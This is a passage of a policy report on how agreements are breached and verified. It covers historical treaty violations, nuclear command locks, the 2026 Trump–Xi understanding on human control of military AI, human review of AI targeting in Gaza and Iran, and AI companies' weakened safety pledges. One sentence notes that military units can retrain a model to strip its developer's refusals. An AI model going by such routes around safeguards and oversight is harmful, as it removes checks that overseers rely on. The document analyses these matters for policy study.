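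The Chinese government inspected companies across the country, closed illegal producers and set up more monitoring. Its inspectors reported finding far less CFC-11 than the atmospheric data implied, but emissions fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had dropped by about 10,000 tonnes a year between 2014–2017 and 2019, to roughly 5,000 tonnes, their level before 2013. A second study by Montzka's team found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. However, the gas already trapped in new foam will leak out for decades. Park and colleagues put this extra stock in eastern China at up to 112,000 tonnes.

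### The Lavelle affair

In November 1968 the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam under unwritten understandings whose terms North Vietnam disputed. American aircraft could still fly over the North but could attack only if the enemy fired at them or tracked them with certain radars. The Pentagon called such attacks "protective reaction".

General John Lavelle commanded the US Air Force units in Vietnam. According to the air force's investigation, his aircraft carried out at least 28 raids between November 1971 and March 1972 that the rules did not allow, and his units falsely reported enemy fire to justify them. Lonnie Franks, a sergeant told to help falsify the reports, wrote to Senator Harold Hughes in February 1972. The air force sent an inspector, removed Lavelle from command within weeks and retired him at a lower rank. The air force chief of staff told Congress that Lavelle had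 exceeded his authority. Lavelle replied that his superiors had encouraged him to interpret the rules broadly, and he denied ordering false reports.

Lavelle's air strikes looked like an unauthorised breach until 2007, when Aloysius Casey, a retired general, and his son Patrick published an account of Nixon's secret White House recordings in *Air Force Magazine*. On 3 February 1972 Nixon had agreed that aircraft could attack missile sites whether or not the sites had fired first, and had said that the military should keep calling these attacks "protective reaction". That June, after the scandal became public, he told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he did not want Lavelle to take the blame, but he did not defend Lavelle publicly. Melvin Laird, the former defence secretary, wrote in 2007 that he too had urged commanders to interpret the rules liberally.

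The recordings do not clear Lavelle completely. Nixon gave his approval about three months after the first disputed raid, and it concerned missile sites, while some raids hit other targets. No known recording shows Nixon ordering false reports of enemy fire, although he wanted to give the raids a misleading label in public. In 2010, President Obama nominated Lavelle to be restored to his full rank, but leading senators questioned whether the evidence supported it, and the Senate did not act.

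The affair is therefore hard to classify. The president had approved some of what his government condemned, senior officials had hinted that more was allowed, and the general may still have gone beyond both the approval and the hints. If a minister privately told an AI laboratory that the cap applied only to the other side, the laboratory could end up in a similar position, but without a recording of the conversation.

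### The cases compared

The years in this table run from the first breach to the date when clear evidence reached foreign governments, outside investigators or the public. For the biological weapons programme they run from the signing of the treaty.

| Case | Kind of breach | Years to exposure | Means of exposure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Ordered | 17 (1972–89) | Defectors | Admission in 1992; incomplete dismantling |
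| Soviet whaling | Centrally sustained | 45 (1948–93) | Disclosure by Russian scientists | No penalty; corrected catch records |
| CIA toxin | Reported as unauthorised | 5 (1970–75) | Internal report and search | Senate hearings; closer supervision |
| South Korean enrichment | Reported as unauthorised | 4 (2000–04) | Wider reporting duty | IAEA criticism; access for inspectors |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Ordered within Toshiba Machine; unauthorised for governments | 6 (1981–87) | Informer and probably US intelligence | Convictions, export bans and stronger laws |
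| CFC-11 | Local; possibly tolerated | About 5 (2013–18) | Atmospheric measurements | Crackdown; emissions fell by 2019 |
| Lavelle | Disputed | Under 1 (1971–72); 35 for Nixon's role | Sergeant's letter; later, White House recordings | Loss of command and rank |

The breaches that governments blamed on local units came out within about six years, while the two Soviet programmes lasted for decades. Ordered breaches may be harder to expose because a state can use its secrecy laws and police to protect them. But both long-hidden cases come from the same closed state, and most of the others come from countries with a free press or an active legislature. The exception is China, where the evidence came from sensors outside the country. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of central orders from the effect of a closed political system.

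Nixon's part in the Lavelle affair suggests that central orders matter in open countries too. A sergeant's letter exposed the raids within months, but Nixon's approval of them stayed secret for 35 years.

### Denial, detection and repair

False denials often began with the local unit, and the government then repeated them. Japan's trade ministry relied on Toshiba Machine's false papers, and South Korea assured the IAEA that its laser programme used no nuclear material while the institute was hiding that it did. Because officials can sincerely give false answers, a government's partner would learn little from its denial that a laboratory had exceeded an AI cap unless the government had checked the laboratory's records itself.

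People with inside knowledge helped expose five of the seven breaches, which is one reason to consider whistleblowers as a means of verification. They needed someone to report to. Franks wrote to a senator, the CIA officer answered a director's call for information, and Pasechnik had to leave his country. Berzin objected in writing for decades, but only people who already knew about the hunt could read his objections.

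Outside checks had mixed results. Observers on the whaling ships failed to stop the illegal catches, but measurements far from any factory exposed the CFC-11 emissions, and two particles revealed South Korea's old plutonium work. CFC-11 has to escape into air that other countries can sample. A training run leaves no comparable trace of its size, so similar monitoring may not work for AI.

Governments repaired breaches most successfully when they wanted to keep the agreement and had power over the local unit. South Korea gave inspectors access, and Chinese emissions fell within about two years of the first public report. Neither government admitted approving the breach, and being able to blame others may have made it easier to cooperate. An AI agreement that treated every breach as a hostile act would remove that option.

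Some damage outlasted the breach, even when the government cooperated afterwards. The Soviet navy kept its propeller machines, and whale populations take decades to recover. An oversized AI model falls between these cases and the CIA's toxin, because its owner can delete it quickly but outsiders cannot easily confirm that no copy remains.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate of breach

Seven known breaches could be most of the total or a small fraction of it. If outsiders discover 70 per cent of breaches, there were about ten in all, and if they discover 1 per cent, there were about 700. Calculating the breach rate would also require a count of the laboratories, ships and factories that kept the rules, and nobody has compiled one across these agreements.

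Known cases also give a distorted picture of who is responsible. Suppose outsiders discover 20 of 100 ordered breaches and 60 of 100 unauthorised ones. Ordered breaches would then make up a quarter of known cases but half of all breaches. If governments instead hid ordered breaches less carefully than laboratories hid unauthorised ones, ordered breaches would be overrepresented.

The record is also biased because breaches of recent agreements are the least likely to be known. Any study published before 1993 would have counted the Soviet whaling campaign as good compliance, and studies might still do so if the Soviet Union had survived. The South Korean enrichment came to light because a new protocol required a fuller declaration, so the case doesn't show whether countries that never accepted such a protocol ran similar experiments. A clean record in the first years of an AI agreement would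 therefore be hard to interpret.

### When the centre says it did not know

Claiming ignorance is convenient for almost everyone involved. A government that blames its scientists can hope for milder treatment, even though it may still be responsible for a state institute's actions under the law on attribution. A parent company can confine the damage to a subsidiary, as Toshiba tried to do. Officials keep their jobs, and foreign partners who want to save the agreement have reason to accept the claim.

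Governments can also run operations in ways that keep them from knowing what their own units do. At the toxin hearings, Senator Howard Baker asked Colby about "plausible deniability", the practice of running secret operations so that the United States could deny them without clearly being caught in a lie. Colby said the practice was meant to mislead foreign governments, never to keep the US government ignorant of its own actions, but he accepted that it could have that effect. Few people knew about the Fort Detrick project, and they wrote little down. The US Senate committee found in its final report that the CIA had waived its normal administrative controls for work on chemical and biological agents, so its most sensitive projects were among the least supervised.

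The claim that a subordinate acted alone is sometimes true. The CIA branch chief said that the decision to keep the toxin was his own, and because this admission was against his interest, it is more credible than the same claim from a minister. South Korea's account is harder to judge. Inspectors found the reported enrichment consistent with computer models, but they relied mainly on what South Korea told them about who had approved the work. Technical checks on an AI training run would have the same limit. They might establish how many computing operations a laboratory used, but the evidence of who allowed the run would be in conversations, messages and memories that the government under suspicion largely controls.

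## Military command and the use of AI by armed forces

Since the 1950s, governments with nuclear weapons have had to decide how far to trust the officers who hold them. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they order an attack and never to work otherwise. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. If a submarine can fire only after receiving a code from the capital, a rogue crew cannot start a war, but a loyal crew cannot retaliate once an enemy has destroyed the capital.

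Under assertive control, leaders lock the weapons and store warheads away from missiles, accepting some risk that the weapons will fail in a crisis. Under delegative control, leaders rely on the officers' training and loyalty and accept some risk of unauthorised use. Leaders have more reason to delegate if they fear a sudden attack, and less if they distrust their own officers.

### Cuba in 1962 and coded locks

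In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent Cuba nearly 100 tactical nuclear warheads for short-range rockets, coastal cruise missiles and bombers. At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given the local commander, General Issa Pliyev, permission to use tactical weapons against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence ministry had drafted a written order granting this permission, but the minister never signed it. During the crisis, Moscow instructed Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons without its approval, and the historian Mark Kramer has argued that Pliyev therefore had no such authority at the time.

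The warheads apparently had no coded locks, so Moscow's instructions could not physically stop anyone from using them. US planners knew about some of the launchers but not that the warheads had arrived. If American troops had landed, they might have faced a nuclear attack that Moscow had forbidden, and Washington would almost certainly have treated it as a Soviet decision.

That June, President Kennedy had ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces held some of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. A unit cannot arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

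How well a lock works also depends on the organisation that manages it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that US Strategic Air Command had for years kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the command had quietly turned assertive control back into delegative control.

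### Locks for software

A nuclear warhead is a single object with a built-in lock, but a military unit can copy an AI model's files, and a copy without the access check works just as well. The unit's engineers can also retrain the model to remove the developer's refusals, which takes far less computing power than training the original.

Short decision times add to the difficulty. A president might have several minutes to decide on a single release of nuclear weapons, but a ship's crew under drone attack may have only a few seconds for each drone, and jamming may have cut their link to headquarters. The crew could not wait for a code every time, so their commander would ask for permission in advance, and granting it would amount to delegating the decision.

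Central control is easier when a model is too large for a unit's own computers and runs in a data centre. Headquarters can then identify each user, record every request and cut off a unit that breaks the rules. It would learn much more about daily use than it could from a coded lock. But a unit that loses its connection also loses the model, so commanders have good reason to demand local copies. An armed force may therefore have assertive control over large planning systems and delegative control over the software in its drones.

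### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper quoted Bessent as telling CNBC the next day that the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

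These phrases have different requirements. Requiring a human role in "any" military decision would cover a single drone strike, but a rule about launching major operations would not. If a general launches 500 drones and lets their software choose what to hit, the operation complies with the last phrase because a human launched it, even though the drones are acting autonomously in what may well be a major military action.

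The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The passage does not mention weapons or military decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs applies the phrase to AI in general. The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it.

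The details are hard to establish without a written text. The White House did not answer Frudd's request for more detail (*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would contain or how they would apply. NBC had asked him what the minimum limits he mentioned would be, and he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

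The armed forces may not have been represented at the meeting. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* listed seven American and eight Chinese officials who attended, including the foreign, finance and trade officials on whom the AI dialogue also relies. It listed no defence minister or serving officer on either side, although the list may be incomplete. Someone will still have to turn the understanding on AI into military orders. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. That plan could include a written version of the understanding.

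An American commander would also struggle to tell what the president wants. In September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", the Los Angeles Times reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He announced the joint guardrails a day later.

### What the promise would mean in a unit

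An air command's software might recommend 300 targets a day. Unless the government defines "major", the command's lawyers and operations staff will probably decide what the word covers. If they apply it to single strikes, it may cover none of the 300, even though together they make up a large bombing campaign. If they apply it to campaigns, a general's approval on the first morning could cover every later strike.

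"Involved" is just as open. An officer might approve each target, watch the system with the power to stop it, or only set the area and hours in which it may attack. Even a rule that an officer must approve each target can weaken without anyone changing it:

average review time = number of officers × hours worked by each ÷ number of recommendations

Five officers working eight hours each can spend an average of eight minutes on each of 300 recommendations. If better software produces 3,000 recommendations and the staff stays the same, the average falls to 48 seconds, but the command still complies with the rule on paper.

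An approval in a log is weak evidence that an officer checked the software's recommendation. A useful record would also contain the recommendation itself, the evidence the officer opened, the time spent on it and the reasons for any rejection. If officers almost never reject a recommendation, the software may be very accurate or they may have stopped checking. A ministry could find out which by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers reject. US airport security tests its staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

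Such tests would help a government learn what its own units are doing. They would be less convincing to the other country, because the logs contain target lists and intelligence sources that no army wants to share, and because the command could alter the logs.

### Earlier statements on nuclear weapons and military AI

The understanding on nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 was clearer, because both governments published accounts of it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) counts Xi's public agreement as an encouraging sign. The understanding still leaves room for AI in attack-warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the human who decides. A US law passed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

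Groups of states have also issued broader declarations on military AI, none of them binding.

| Statement | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Responsible military use of AI in general |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Testing, training, senior oversight and the ability to switch systems off |
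| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Human involvement, including control over nuclear decisions |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña meeting in Spain endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Of the multilateral texts, the declaration dealt most directly with local units, because it encouraged states to set out clear chains of command and share information about national oversight. Nine months later, according to Bessent, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to a broader principle without these details.

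### American command rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a human to approve each target. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that defend a ship or base under an operator's supervision are among those exempt from review.

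The directive works best when the Pentagon is designing and buying a weapon. A unit's choices in the field depend more on its rules of engagement, its training and the commander's orders. A planning model that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon system. To carry out the Shenzhen understanding, the Pentagon would probably need a new order that defines a major action and states who must approve it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility and judgement, but Congress had not passed either when Frudd wrote in November.

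The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would have to follow such an order. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and AI. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will sit alongside the 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* identified Owen West and Max Strasiser as the command's interim leaders.

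The plan has grown quickly. In April, Hegseth had promised only a sub-unified command, which is subordinate to an existing combatant command. That month the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from about $226 million previously, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

The new command will have "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), but will probably not exist until about September 2027. US Special Operations Command, which has similar powers, can train its forces and develop and buy some of its own equipment. If the new command can do the same, one commander may be responsible both for introducing autonomous systems quickly and for keeping them under human control.

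Hegseth also wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. This is delegative control, and it does not contradict the Shenzhen understanding, because the officers making those decisions would still be human. But people further from the president who made the promise could end up deciding what counts as "major".

Several organisations may make that judgement separately. Each armed service will set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had already created a separate body with almost the same name in April, as it announced in *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

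### What is known of Chinese practice

China has published no detailed equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but it has submitted papers to UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2022 it described as unacceptable a lethal weapon that operates with no human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns to behave in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. On a strict reading, a weapon that chooses its own targets but can be switched off would be acceptable.

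The Chinese armed forces formally practise assertive control. Xi Jinping chairs the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and in many units a political commissar shares authority with the commander, so a unit might find it hard to adopt a new AI system without approval. But formal control does not guarantee that leaders know what happens below them. Since 2023, Xi has removed many senior officers in corruption investigations, including commanders of the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles.

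Public tenders and research papers show Chinese military interest in AI for planning, drone swarms and target recognition, but they don't show whether officers check a system's recommendations. China last fought a major war in 1979, so there are no combat accounts to compare with those from Israel, Ukraine or the United States. It would be hard to prove either an American claim that Chinese units use AI without human review or a Chinese claim that humans always review it.

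### Whether human review holds in the field

The best-known account of human review in combat concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call published interviews by Yuval Abraham with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after a sample check found them about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

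One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people on the list were wrongly marked, and checking the target's sex would have caught few of them.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The army and the six officers disagree about what the rules were, as well as whether officers followed them. The officers said the army had authorised the quick checks. If so, units were not escaping their commanders' control. The officers' accounts are similar, which makes them stronger evidence than a single account, but outsiders cannot check them against the army's logs.

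In February 2025, the Associated Press reported from internal company data that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen nearly 200-fold by March 2024. The data do not measure how carefully anyone checked the results. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the agency that up to 20 people once needed a day or more to approve a single air strike, but that the army was now approving hundreds a week. An unnamed intelligence officer described targeting errors that began with machine mistranslations of Arabic. The army again said that analysts and senior officers examined targets independently.

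In Ukraine, radio jamming has led drone pilots to make decisions earlier in an attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in March 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Typically, the pilot chooses the target and the software follows it after the radio link fails. A human is involved in the attack but may be unable to stop it if a civilian walks into view.

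American forces used AI on a much larger scale against Iran in 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to hit. Cooper is the responsible commander, but he also has an obvious interest in giving this assurance. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon's Maven system, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets.

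On the first day of that campaign, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed many children. The New York Times, again citing unnamed officials, reported that a preliminary military inquiry blamed the United States and traced the strike to outdated target data. The officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. If they were right, people were involved at every stage and still failed to notice that the building was a school. A rule to prevent the strike would have needed to require more than human involvement, perhaps a check of how old the data were.

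None of these accounts includes a unit's complete review records. Named commanders describe the official rule, while most descriptions of hurried checking come from anonymous sources. Together, the accounts make it fairly likely that human review becomes less thorough as the number of targets grows, but they do not show how often this happens.

### What a supplier can enforce

A company that supplies a model might act as another check on the units that use it. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this idea. Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that military AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

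Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude its products from defence contractors' military work.

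Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The court papers are the best evidence on what a supplier can control. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran the company's government business, swore in a written declaration that it could do neither. He stated that once Claude was running on the military's closed networks, Anthropic could not log in or see what users typed, and any update needed the government's approval. Anthropic had reason to stress its lack of control because it was answering a charge of possible sabotage, but the declaration fits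 the way closed networks normally work.

If Ramasamy was right, Anthropic's limits depended mainly on the military's willingness to honour them and on any refusals the company had trained into the model. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that US forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order to stop using it. The phase-out period allowed its use in the Iran strikes. That period also suggests that a command can come to depend on a model so heavily that even the president cannot remove it immediately.

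OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. According to extracts the company published, the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause may restrict little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require approval of each target and the Pentagon can change the policy. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud and keep control of its own safety software, which could give it more practical influence than a supplier has over model files on a closed network.

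A cloud provider can withdraw services from a military unit, but it may not know how the unit uses them. In August 2025 the Guardian, *+972* and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and the following month cut the unit off from some storage and AI services. It could do so because it ran the servers, but it had not been reading its customer's data and acted only after the journalists' report. The unit had reportedly begun to move the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

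## How AI companies have kept their commitments

AI companies have made safety promises to governments and the public since 2023. A company's leaders employ the teams that train its models, so they should find it easier to keep a promise than a government that has to work through a regulator or an army. Several groups of researchers have checked whether the companies keep their promises.

### The 2023 White House commitments

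In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

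*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

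The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies. Only Anthropic had documented an insider-threat programme, which is one of the few ways for leaders to notice employees who copy or use a model against orders.

A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reason to keep security measures secret and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. The scores also don't show what the companies would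 have done without the commitments. For example, all of them reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and the six replies it received suggested a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues summarise the magazine's findings as progress on testing and watermarking, with less evidence of progress on sharing information and public reporting.

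### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This last promise is the closest that companies have come to accepting a limit on training, although they set the thresholds themselves.

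*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so some of the low scores seem to reflect choice as well as the difficulty of the task. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational. They work for SaferAI, which helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

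The frameworks leave the decision to stop with senior executives. OpenAI's leaders can accept remaining risks and act without the company's safety advisory group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. Seven of the 12 frameworks contained nothing on internal audit. Few people inside a company would have the formal power to prevent its leaders from exceeding a limit.

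Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks without assessing whether the companies followed them, so a company that ignored a detailed framework would still score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, partly because no standardised external audits existed. Even a reviewer with access to a company has to decide what counts as compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that grading the commitments as written leaves a lot open to interpretation, and considers first translating them into specific controls that a reviewer can check.

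The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer and broader audit. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index covers conduct as well as documents, but some of its 37 indicators partly measure agreement with the institute. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and on another for answering the institute's survey.

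### Missed, broken and rewritten promises

Stelling and colleagues list six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish the promised framework on time: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

A company breaks a promise by acting against it while it is still in force, and companies often deny having done so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a first model card for it, a document describing the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. It had labelled the first version of the model experimental, and the commitments did not settle whether an experimental version counted as a release. A treaty on training could leave similar doubt about whether it covers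 experimental training runs.

The case against xAI is stronger. It had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded these thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI could argue that the draft was not a commitment.

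Companies can also change a commitment before they have to act on it. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the model it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while rivals carried on.

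Anthropic explained its reasons at length but did not list every change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the policy with the previous version and counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were additions. Anthropic's explanation did not describe 58 of the changes precisely enough for a reader to identify them, and it did not mention 27 of those even in general terms. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

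Zhu found a similar pattern across seven companies. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent were weakenings, removals or relocations. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as strengthening lowers that share to about 48 per cent. Companies were less open about what they loosened. Their accounts did not precisely identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude did much of the coding and all the reliability checks, and no other person independently coded the changes. The percentages are therefore less certain than the individual examples, which anyone can check against the published texts.

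The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

A company that changes its policy before acting does not breach the policy if it follows the new version, but it may still break a promise to someone else. A pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, which made no exception for a company that was behind. Nobody has the authority to rule on this, because the Seoul commitments have no court or complaints procedure.

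### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and deals with any problems.
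3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes what they identify.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. According to the Indian news agency IANS, it fits on one page and creates no enforceable federal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to work out standards together.

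These layers could help a board discover that a research team had ignored its orders. They would help much less with a breach that the company's leaders had ordered, because the company chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody is required to send the auditor's findings to a regulator.

It is too early to judge whether companies have complied with the AI Responsibility Accord. Members of the Trump administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that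 a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, or by the start of February, when the first results of the Accord might be available.

### Voluntary pledges, national rules and a treaty

Companies may comply with a treaty better than their weakened pause pledges suggest. Anthropic changed its policy mainly because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and a treaty that also restrained those rivals would remove much of that reason. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. None of the companies offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that everyone could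 verify.

Yet a treaty would also make cheating more valuable. If every other company stopped at the cap, one that secretly continued could gain a lead it could never get in an open race. Nobody has yet been able to observe how companies respond to that temptation.

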